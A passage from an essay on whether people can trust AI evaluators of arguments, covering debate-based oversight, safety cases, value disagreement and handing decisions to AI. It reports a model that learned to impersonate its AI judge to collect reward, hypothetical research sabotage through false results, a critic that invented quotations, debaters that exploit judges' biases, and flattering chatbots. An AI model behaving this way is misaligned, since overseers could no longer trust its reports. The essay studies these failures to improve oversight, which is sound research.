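Financial interests still matter. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The company that sells an evaluator has a financial interest even if the program itself has none, so the council can ask who trained it and who would gain from its verdicts.

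### When evaluators agree

Asking several evaluators is the obvious check, but agreement can be worth a great deal or nothing. Suppose the council thinks that yes and no are equally likely, and an evaluator that is right 90% of the time says yes. The odds are now 9 to 1 in favour of yes. If another evaluator then agrees, Goldman's analysis gives

new odds = old odds × P(it agrees, if the first is right) / P(it agrees, if the first is wrong)

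Each of the added evaluators in this table is also right 90% of the time, taken alone.

| Added evaluator | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its mistakes independently | 90% | 10% | 81 to 1 |
| Repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 94% | 50% | 17 to 1 |
| A copy | 100% | 100% | 9 to 1 |

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He argues that their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief, however many followers there are. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this isn't always true. A large following might be evidence, for example, if people are good at choosing whom to follow. That reason wouldn't apply to copies of a program, which didn't choose whom to follow.

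Different models may be less independent of each other than the council needs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases in which a cheap judging model was confident but wrong according to the answer key. A jury of three stronger language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases. If models share their confident mistakes this often, we can learn almost nothing from their agreement in such cases. But when several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong, as it was for some of the physics problems given to GPT-6 Astra. The council couldn't tell by counting votes whether the models or the key were wrong.

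### Records, rewordings and planted errors

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. So a novice can confirm that astronomers have a special ability without learning any astronomy.

This works at least as well for machines, because a machine can take a long test in an afternoon. An evaluator that is wrong 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of getting all of 300 randomly chosen cases right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 300 cases is therefore good evidence that the evaluator's error rate on similar cases is below 1%.

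The difficulty is finding cases that later events can settle. "Shops will sell more" is one, because the council can count the takings a year later. Watching who still gets to the pharmacy could partly settle whether the car-park reply answers the pharmacy objection. But no event in the street will ever show that the library remark is irrelevant.

Rewording a letter, like swapping the order of two arguments, can expose mistakes without an answer key. If the council submits each letter in two wordings, and the evaluator gives opposite answers to a yes-or-no question on 10% of the pairs, at least 5% of its answers must be wrong. But an evaluator that always gives both wordings the same answer could still be wrong every time. Somebody also has to decide whether the two wordings mean the same thing. For example, "a car park nearby" leaves out the distance given in "a car park 400 metres away".

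Another test is to plant errors in good arguments and see how many the evaluator finds. Suppose it finds 95 of 100 planted errors, along with 19 real ones that nobody had noticed. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 20 real ones and it missed about one. The test should also include arguments known to be sound, or an evaluator that objected to everything would get a perfect score. But people can plant only errors they can think of, and a better evaluator is most useful for finding errors they would not think of.

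An AI could plant subtler errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) proposes an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, also using AI, tries to catch them. This would show which kinds of error get past reviewers, at least among those the first AI could invent.

### From fields with answers to fields without

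Most of these tests work best in mathematics, programming and forecasting. People would also like to trust evaluators in philosophy and in the more theoretical parts of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. So it matters whether an evaluator with a good record in the first group of fields is also reliable in the second.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides fields by how people evaluate work in them. In some fields, people check whether a number improved, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they use experiments and mathematics, and have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, they mostly have to evaluate work by thinking about it, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker.

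He also separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still check its authors' reputation and other physicists' reviews. The two kinds of evidence often depend on each other. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

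For an AI, studying the process means finding out how its behaviour generalises. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to guess how well a model trained on levels 1 and 2 would do on level 3. The guess is reasonable if the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2. Generalisation from physics to philosophy is harder to test this way, because people agree on the answers to few philosophical problems.

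Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument. Developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it learns to design a test that reveals whether another model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training may not help, and nobody can measure how well the skill carried over unless they can already judge the new tests.

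Models write well even though writing has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is because people find writing easy to judge, so their feedback guided training well. They are more worried about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, for example, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Later experiments and theory corrected them. Experiments rarely settle conceptual questions, and the correction could come too late if the question is whether a powerful AI is safe to deploy.

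One reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly argues that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in measures such as revenue, whereas we can only use fallible human judgement to determine whether an AI is aligned.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He would start by automating the alignment research that people can test by experiment, then use a huge amount of that work to study and improve ways of evaluating the research they can't test. That order seems right, because it puts off the hardest judgements until people have better tools. But someone will still have to decide whether methods that worked on testable questions also work on untestable ones.

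Bowkis and colleagues suggest some partial tests. One is to give a model the records of a research project that finished after the model's training data ends, and see whether it makes the judgement calls that turned out well. Another is to use questions that experts find easy and non-experts find hard, so that the experts can judge how much a method helps the non-experts. Neither test covers questions that no human can judge.

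Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about alignment, has long argued that people should work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress. With a good enough account of philosophical reasoning, people could check whether a machine was reasoning well even when they couldn't check its conclusions. Nobody has such an account yet, and producing one is itself a philosophical problem. If people asked an AI to produce it, they would have to judge the result without already having one.

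### What approval rewards

Developers usually train a model on questions without an answer key by rewarding answers that people approve of. This removes the mistakes people notice. Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers notice 80 of the mistakes. If training eliminates exactly those 80, the evaluator's error rate falls from 10% to 2%. But if the reviewers check it again, they will find no mistakes, because the remaining 20 are the kind they miss.

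Training an evaluator on reviewers' approval can also make it worse. If the reviewers reject some correct verdicts, the evaluator learns to give wrong ones instead. A model that optimizes only for approval may also use jargon or a confident tone if these earn approval more easily than being right.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this with a weaker AI as the reviewer. They trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a smaller model judged its answer correct. They knew the right answers but didn't use them in training. The trained model's rewards kept rising, while its accuracy rose for a time and then fell.

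The model had learned to insert remarks into its solutions that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions did this less than a third of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers, and without them could not have seen that accuracy was falling. A council that trained an evaluator on its own approval would see that approval rising but not any fall in accuracy.

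### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using a second AI to help a human check the first. In *AI safety via debate*, two equally capable AIs give different answers to a question. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so honesty is the best way to win.

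Suppose the plan for closing the street runs to 300 pages, and a councillor asks whether people who can't walk far will still be able to reach the pharmacy. One AI answers yes, because a minibus will run from the car park to the pharmacy door. Its opponent objects that the minibus has steps, which many of these people can't climb. The first AI cites page 212, which requires the operator to fit a ramp. The opponent points out that page 212 gives the operator until June, but the street closes in January. The councillor turns to page 212, finds the deadline, and decides for the opponent.

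She has read one page out of 300. She could accept that the minibus exists without checking, because the AI with most to gain from denying it didn't. But she had to decide for herself that five months without a ramp matters. The debate gave her a smaller question than the one she started with, but she still had to judge whether a reply answers an objection.

Irving and his co-authors support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can solve only problems in P, the class of problems that can be solved reasonably quickly. With one adviser, who may be dishonest, the judge can also handle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check, such as a large sudoku that the adviser has filled in. With two advisers who argue against each other, the judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, the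 class that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

A board game shows why an opponent helps. Suppose a game lasts 20 moves, with ten options at each, and someone claims that the first player can always force a win. There are 10²⁰ possible games, so no judge could check them all. But if two perfect players compete, one trying to show that the claim is true and the other that it is false, a single game settles the claim, and the judge only has to see who won. A debate works the same way, with objections and replies in place of moves. The judge follows only one sequence of them, out of the enormous number possible in a debate about the street.

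The result assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge is right about the final position. The second assumption is harder to meet in a debate about a street than in a board game, where the rules determine who won. The final position in the street debate is something like the five months without a ramp, and two honest councillors could disagree about how to judge it.

### Flaws that nobody can find

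A debater can also win with a bad argument if the opponent can't locate the flaw. The 2025 paper *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates these obfuscated arguments with an example about prime numbers, which it credits to Barnes.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. To support the claim, the debater divides all the possible values for the smaller of its two factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that no factor lies in it. All but one of these claims are true. The honest opponent knows that one must be false, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But finding the factor could take longer than the age of the universe. If the opponent has to pick one claim to dispute, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

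The judge can't accept "there is a mistake in there somewhere" on its own, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument. In this example the opponent could instead run the fast test in front of the judge, but many questions may have no such shortcut.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this problem by changing the opponent's job. One AI, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover must then pick an estimate it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that claim. In the example, the estimator can say that each range has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing the factor. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't improve on those estimates, so it gains nothing by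 hiding the flaw.

With this change, an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as its opponent, but only under an assumption called stability. Roughly, there must be a version of the honest argument whose conclusion would not change if the probabilities were slightly wrong. A long chain of reasoning can easily fail this requirement. If an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them correct, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole argument gets only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Each estimate is too nearly correct for the prover to gain much by challenging it. An argument that rests on several separate reasons is much safer. It is unknown how many important questions have stable arguments, and a judge must still assess the smallest claims correctly.

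### Do debates help human judges?

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues let AI debaters quote from a story that the judges couldn't see. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the story correctly, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Some of that gain came from the debaters revealing what the story said. In another 2024 study, from Google DeepMind, AI judges could see everything the debaters could on many of the tasks. On those tasks, judges who saw a debate didn't reliably do better than judges who answered alone.

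Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier finding that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. This should worry a council that plans to rely on one highly capable adviser, though the consultant in these experiments had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time.

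In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a consultancy. Their final judgements correlated with the truth at 0.41 after debates and 0.20 after consultancies. Debate helped most when the judges already held mainstream scientific views. Sceptical judges became less overconfident, but otherwise responded similarly to the two methods.

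In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Guessing would score 50% in this table.

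| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |

Only the gains in the second and last rows were statistically significant. Both groups had started below the level of guessing, so debate was partly undoing false beliefs that the experiment had deliberately included. A score of 57.6% isn't good enough for a council to act on. When judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, but they were that confident in little more than a quarter of their judgements. Discussing the debate in groups added nothing to reading it and voting.

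Judges also respond to how debaters present their case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a bias in human judgement. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only debates in which the rhetoric swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates. But nobody had trained the debaters to win, and training might well teach them more effective tricks.

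Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap.

### Do they help AI judges?

People are too slow to judge millions of training examples, so in practice AI models would do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues found that debate made some models more accurate judges and others less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

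Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, may have found part of the reason. They had weaker models judge whether a stronger model's answers to programming and logic puzzles were correct. Adding a critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections for itself. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report what the critic had said without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish that these conditions determine whether a critic helps, but it is plausible that they do.

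In that study, a single objection from the critic produced nearly all the benefit. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, although the PSPACE argument depends on a long exchange of moves. The puzzles may have been too short for a longer exchange to help.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate in training, where it is supposed to matter most. When they added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the model's solution was wrong, the model stopped impersonating the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, its accuracy then stayed near that peak, which would be valuable in a field where nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

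This is the best evidence so far that debate can work as a training method, but the setup needed care. In early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its objections to between 50 and 150 words. With a weaker judge, the critic began inventing quotations. An extra round, in which the model could answer the critic, made up for much of the judge's weakness, though the model's answers were full of capital letters and accusations. In a separate test, a critic rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth learned only slowly. The tasks were also mathematics problems with a single right answer. Kenton and colleagues have not yet tried the method on tasks without one, where they expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning.

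### What the safety case asks of people

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long written them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument is that the AI has become good at debate, that this skill makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its work can tolerate a few errors. The paper concludes that this argument "is not strong with current techniques".

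Whether training debaters to win also makes them honest depends on the people who judge the debates. Judges can occasionally be wrong as long as their mistakes are random, because a debater can't plan on random mistakes and honesty is still the best strategy on average. But if judges make the same mistake every time, as Liu's judges tended to when one side used the right rhetoric, training will reward debaters for exploiting it.

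According to Bowkis and colleagues, methods such as debate generally assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each of the small questions at the end. They doubt that this will always be possible. One of their examples is how relevant an experiment on a specially built model is to whether a different model is secretly scheming, which is the kind of question experts disagree about. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about difficult subjects. He thinks a giant team of crowd workers would struggle to evaluate new work in string theory, even if AIs debated the relevant considerations in front of them.

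Someone, perhaps the judges, must also combine the small verdicts. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all are wrong is at least 5%. Whoever combines the verdicts therefore has to recognise that the ten papers make essentially one point. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method handles this kind of redundancy judgement well. Such judgements will probably get harder as AI systems write more of the papers, because those systems share training data and methods.

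*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases on other grounds. AI researchers have tended to write them after development to justify deployment, whereas engineers in established industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. A document written to justify a decision is the kind most likely to leave out objections its writers can't answer.

A safety case is an argument, so someone has to judge whether its evidence is relevant and whether it answers the objections. A company could give that job to another AI, but it would then need a reason to trust that AI, and so on in a regress like the Tortoise's. People can stop the regress only at something they can check themselves, such as a forecast that came true or the deadline on page 212.

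## Who decides what counts as relevant when people want different things?

Even an evaluator the council could trust completely wouldn't end every dispute about the street. Suppose it establishes that closing the street would raise the shops' takings by a tenth and leave 40 people without an easy way to reach the pharmacy. A baker and a librarian both accept these figures, and neither makes a mistake of fact or reasoning, but they still disagree. The librarian thinks a town shouldn't cut anyone off from their medicine for the sake of trade, so she considers the pharmacy objection decisive. The baker agrees that the harm is real, but thinks the benefit to several thousand other people outweighs it.

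Values can also determine whether a remark is relevant at all. Suppose someone writes that the street held a weekly market for 600 years. If this turned out to be false, the librarian, who cares about the town's history, would see less reason to close the street to cars, but the baker's view wouldn't change. The remark is therefore relevant to the librarian but not to the baker under Hoffmann and Catrambone's switching test. Explanations similarly depend on van Fraassen's contrast class, so a good answer for one questioner can be useless to another.

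Some argumentation programs allow for people wanting different things. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) cites work by Trevor Bench-Capon and Paul Dunne on audiences who accept the same facts and still rationally disagree. In this kind of framework, each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The pharmacy objection promotes access and the shops argument promotes trade. The case for closing therefore stands for the baker, who ranks trade above access, but falls for the librarian, who does not. A program can compute both results, but somebody has to supply the rankings.

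### Facts, preferences and choices

What an AGI could do about such a disagreement depends on its cause. Sometimes people who seem to have different values are missing a fact. If the librarian thinks 40 people would lose access and the baker thinks four would, an AGI could ask the pharmacy, study the bus routes and compare towns that have closed similar streets. The two might then agree.

Sometimes people already have a preference but haven't told the machine. The council, for example, may know that it cares more about the next ten years than about this year's takings. An AGI could ask, or infer the preference from past decisions. Asking is safer, because behaviour is ambiguous evidence. The librarian drives to work along the street every day, but a program would be wrong to infer from this that she objects for her own convenience.

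The hardest disagreements are about a choice that nobody has yet made. If the council has never decided how much trade it would give up to spare 40 people a difficult journey, an AGI can't find the answer in the council's files or in anyone's head. The AGI could work out what people would lose under each option, identify which options fit the council's earlier decisions, and draft compromises, such as closing the street only on Saturdays. It could perhaps predict what the council would choose, but the councillors could read the prediction and decide otherwise.

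A sufficiently intelligent machine might settle this by discovering objective moral truths, if there are any. But morality might permit several ways of running a street without picking one, and people have no established answers against which to check a machine's moral discoveries.

A disagreement is often partly about facts and partly about what people want, and an AGI could help to separate the two by asking each resident what would change their mind. If the librarian would accept the closure as long as the pharmacy delivered for free, the residents could then find out what deliveries would cost. This could greatly narrow the dispute before anyone had to weigh trade against access.

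### Why raters disagree

Tests of AI judges often average the verdicts of several human raters. This works well if the raters disagree because of careless mistakes, but if they want different things, the average mostly reflects the outlook of the largest group among them.

Some evidence suggests that raters' outlook matters. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite studies which found that language models express values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They attribute this partly to the people whose ratings shaped the models, who come disproportionately from rich, educated, Western societies. Careless mistakes by raters wouldn't explain this slant, because they wouldn't favour one part of the world. But some of it could come from the mostly English text that models learn from.

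*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) presents about 900 questions on which people disagree. One set consists of 43 moral dilemmas that 25 people had each answered yes or no, with at most 70% giving the same answer. If everyone held the same view and gave the wrong answer by accident 10% of the time, a split that even would occur about once in 440 dilemmas, so careless mistakes are a poor explanation. But people who found a dilemma too hard might have guessed, and we can't tell guesses from firm views with only one round of answers. Asking the same people again a month later would help, because guesses would change more often than firm views.

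The study also sorts disagreements by their source, and only some come from differences of outlook. People disagree about whether to paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis because ethical principles conflict. They disagree about whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music because tastes differ, and about parallel universes because nobody knows whether they exist. None of these people were rating arguments, so this is only indirect evidence about the raters in Wachsmuth's study, who often disagreed about relevance. But it suggests that more training or more raters wouldn't remove all such disagreement.

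### Judges that take sides

A neutral evaluator should be able to recognise when people disagree because their values differ. Radharapu and colleagues tested five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models were mostly neutral when asked directly and offered "debatable" or a similar answer as an option. Without that option, GPT-4o often picked a side.

The researchers then used the same models as judges. Each judge saw two answers of up to 100 words, one for each side, and could declare a tie. On questions of public controversy, the share of neutral verdicts was 79 to 96 percentage points lower than when the models answered directly. It was 46 to 68 points lower when the judges scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, and 35 to 75 points lower when they judged a three-round debate.

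These figures probably overstate how partisan the judges were. They were told to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so a judge could prefer one answer because it was better written. Even a one-point difference, such as scores of 8 and 7, counted as taking a side. But the judges did lean consistently on some questions. In moral dilemmas they often favoured saving more lives, and they tended to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections.

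Changing the debaters made little difference to how often a judge called a tie. Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8% to 11% of the debates it judged, and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%. How often a judge calls a tie therefore seems to depend more on the judge than on the arguments.

Newer models may behave differently. Radharapu and colleagues also acknowledge that neutrality isn't always right, since developers may want a model to answer some disputed questions firmly. The results are still a warning to the council, because a chatbot might tell a councillor that trade and access are both legitimate priorities, then consistently give higher marks to letters about trade. She would have no reason to suspect this unless she had tested the chatbot in both roles.

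### Two designs for public deliberation

One response is to keep the machine from judging content at all. Syed and colleagues start from the problem that when 100,000 people submit arguments before a vote, each voter can read only a few. Whoever or whatever chooses those few has a large influence on the result. They propose a published rule that never reads the text. Each voter endorses one argument when voting, and people can register that one argument reinforces or rebuts another. In its simplest form, the rule is

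score = own endorsements + α × endorsements of arguments it reinforces + β × endorsements of arguments it rebuts

Each voter sets α and β. In the paper's example, a city is voting on whether to extend its night buses, and the ballot shows each voter the two highest-scoring arguments on each side. The table lists the arguments in favour, with α set to 0.5 throughout.

| Argument | Endorsements | Registered link | Score, β = 0.5 | Score, β = 1 |
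|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers are stranded after 23:00 | 46 | none | 46 | 46 |
| Night buses reduce drink-driving crashes | 31 | rebuts an objection with 9 | 35.5 | 40 |
| The city already has the buses, so the extra cost is small | 12 | rebuts an objection with 39 | 31.5 | 51 |
| Shift workers mostly have low incomes | 4 | reinforces the argument with 46 | 27 | 27 |
| Fewer cars at night means lower emissions | 3 | none | 3 | 3 |

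A voter who leaves β at 0.5 sees the arguments about stranded workers and crashes. A voter who wants to see how each side answers the other's popular points can raise β to 1, which replaces the argument about crashes with the one about cost. Syed and colleagues call this "configuration" and distinguish it from "personalisation", in which a system holds a private model of the user. Anyone can recompute a configured list and see exactly why it differs from their own.

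The rule leaves all three judgements to people and can't detect their mistakes. If the pharmacy objection had 200 endorsements, the car-park reply would gain 100 points at β = 0.5 merely because someone registered it as a rebuttal. Repetition is a bigger problem. In the paper's simulations, voters normally saw about 81% of the reasons in circulation. When a quarter of the electorate flooded the poll with arguments making the same point, that share fell to 34%, or to 44% if the rule gave more weight to links that more people had registered.

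Without an attack, the lists covered only about three percentage points less than lists from a procedure that could read a label on each argument. Syed and colleagues conclude that a procedure loses very little by not reading the text. But this was an easy test, because when every submission contained proper reasons, choosing arguments at random covered about as much. The voters were also simulated, and the researchers make no claim about how large these effects would be with real voters.

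Enríquez and colleagues would let AI read everything but not pass verdicts. They would use it to translate, moderate, summarise thousands of contributions and prompt people with questions that help them reflect. In one experiment they describe, a model prompted people to set out the arguments for their own position, without adding any information. These people's views became less extreme, and they felt no less in control than other participants.

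They also distinguish between finding agreement and generating it. If many drivers and many pedestrians have separately suggested closing the street on Saturdays, an AI can point this out. If nobody has suggested it and the AI proposes it, they think the AI risks doing the residents' deliberating for them. That seems too strict if the residents can still vote the proposal down, though an AI that decided which compromises reached the ballot would have a lot of power.

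Summarising also takes judgement, even when the summary gives "no verdicts". To turn 2,000 letters into one page, a model has to decide which points are relevant and which repeat one another. Enríquez and colleagues cite a finding that AI summaries under-represent minority views and change with the order of the contributions. If only three letters mention the pharmacy, the summary might well omit it.

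The two designs could offset some of each other's weaknesses. Syed and colleagues would let a model suggest a label for an argument when someone submits it, as long as the author can see and correct the label before any voter sees the argument. An AGI could flag likely duplicates and failed rebuttals by the same procedure. The public could then dispute each flag individually, which is much easier than disputing a summary.

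Voters can choose their own settings for reading lists, because two people can read different lists, but the street has to be open or closed to cars for everyone. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a program with shared settings, ArgEval, which recommends treatments for brain tumours. Users can inspect its arguments and change their strengths, and each correction carries over to every later case where the argument applies. This is efficient if the users are specialists who agree on the aims of treatment. But if the baker corrected the council's evaluator in this way, he would be imposing his priorities on the librarian.

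### Evaluators fitted to their users

An evaluator that adopts each user's values might simply flatter them. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed with them was biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. A company that relied on customer ratings would therefore reward flattery, and its customers would be unlikely to notice.

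Enríquez and colleagues reply that developers should measure how well a system helps people deliberate rather than how satisfied they are, and that the system should sometimes challenge its users. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide what good deliberation is, and a company that earns more from satisfied users may not want to use that measure.

Another reply is to fit the evaluator to the user's priorities and nothing else. It can accept the librarian's view that access matters more than trade, but it must give her and the baker the same answer about whether 400 metres is too far for someone with bad hips. Researchers could test this by describing users with opposite values to the evaluator and checking that its factual answers don't change. Such an evaluator can also contradict its user. If the plan lets disabled drivers park outside the pharmacy, it should tell the librarian that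 her objection is now much weaker by her own standards.

Published settings make some flattery easier to detect. A voter can stop favouring arguments that answer the other side by setting β to 0, but she has to do it deliberately, and she can see what she would have read otherwise. This won't help people who want reassurance, but it prevents a company from reassuring them without their knowledge.

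### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, not to put it in charge. They compare this to driving, which people should do much less of if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

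Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In February he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). His colleague Dean Ball had criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. Ball said people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent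 Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*).

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared this to autocracy, which people can reject even if an autocrat would decide more efficiently. He also distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his previous remarks, and Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it.

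In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Five days later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

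These companies all sell AI that does more and more of people's work, and their leaders all say that people should govern, so their stated positions are closer than their quarrel makes them seem. The council's evaluator doesn't fit neatly on either side of Amodei's distinction. Sorting letters by relevance looks like a task, but if the councillors read only the letters it selects, the evaluator has a share in governing the town.

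### Would accuracy be enough?

The comparison with self-driving cars is persuasive because passengers agree that a good journey is one without a crash, and anyone can count crashes. The baker and the librarian don't agree on what a good street is, so no statistics could show that a machine runs streets better than the council does. A machine can predict the consequences of closing the street more accurately than people can, but it can't be accurate about a choice that nobody has made yet.

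Even when a question has a correct answer, knowing it doesn't give an adviser the authority to decide. A surgeon who correctly judges that a patient needs an operation still needs the patient's consent. Syed and colleagues make a similar argument about public procedures. Nobody defends the secret ballot by saying it measures preferences more accurately than open voting, and a vote count that nobody could audit would be unacceptable even if it were accurate. They think a machine whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct is unsuitable for making binding public decisions, however good its results.

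That argument is strongest against opaque machines. Suppose instead that an AGI published all its reasoning and could predict exactly what the residents would decide after a month of careful discussion. The council could then skip the discussion, but the residents would have had no chance to change the outcome, and those on the losing side might reasonably refuse to accept it. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that people more readily accept decisions they dislike if they think the process was fair and included them. People might come to regard such predictions as fair, but that would be for them to decide.

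Insisting that humans decide can do harm, and the people harmed may not be the ones who insisted. If an evaluator correctly warned that someone would die at a junction every year and the council ignored the warning, it would be a poor defence to say that the decision was the council's to make. The council can have a duty to take advice seriously because it is accurate, and can be wrong to reject it.

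Broad agreement can also be a good reason to delegate. The council could vote to let an evaluator set the timing of the traffic lights, because nearly everyone wants shorter queues and fewer accidents. The evaluator's authority would come from that vote, and the council could withdraw it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that this kind of control can weaken without anyone seizing power, because voting and consumer choice lose influence as AI replaces human work and thought. A council that delegates should therefore set a date when the power lapses unless the council votes to renew it.

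## What would people lose if they stopped judging for themselves?

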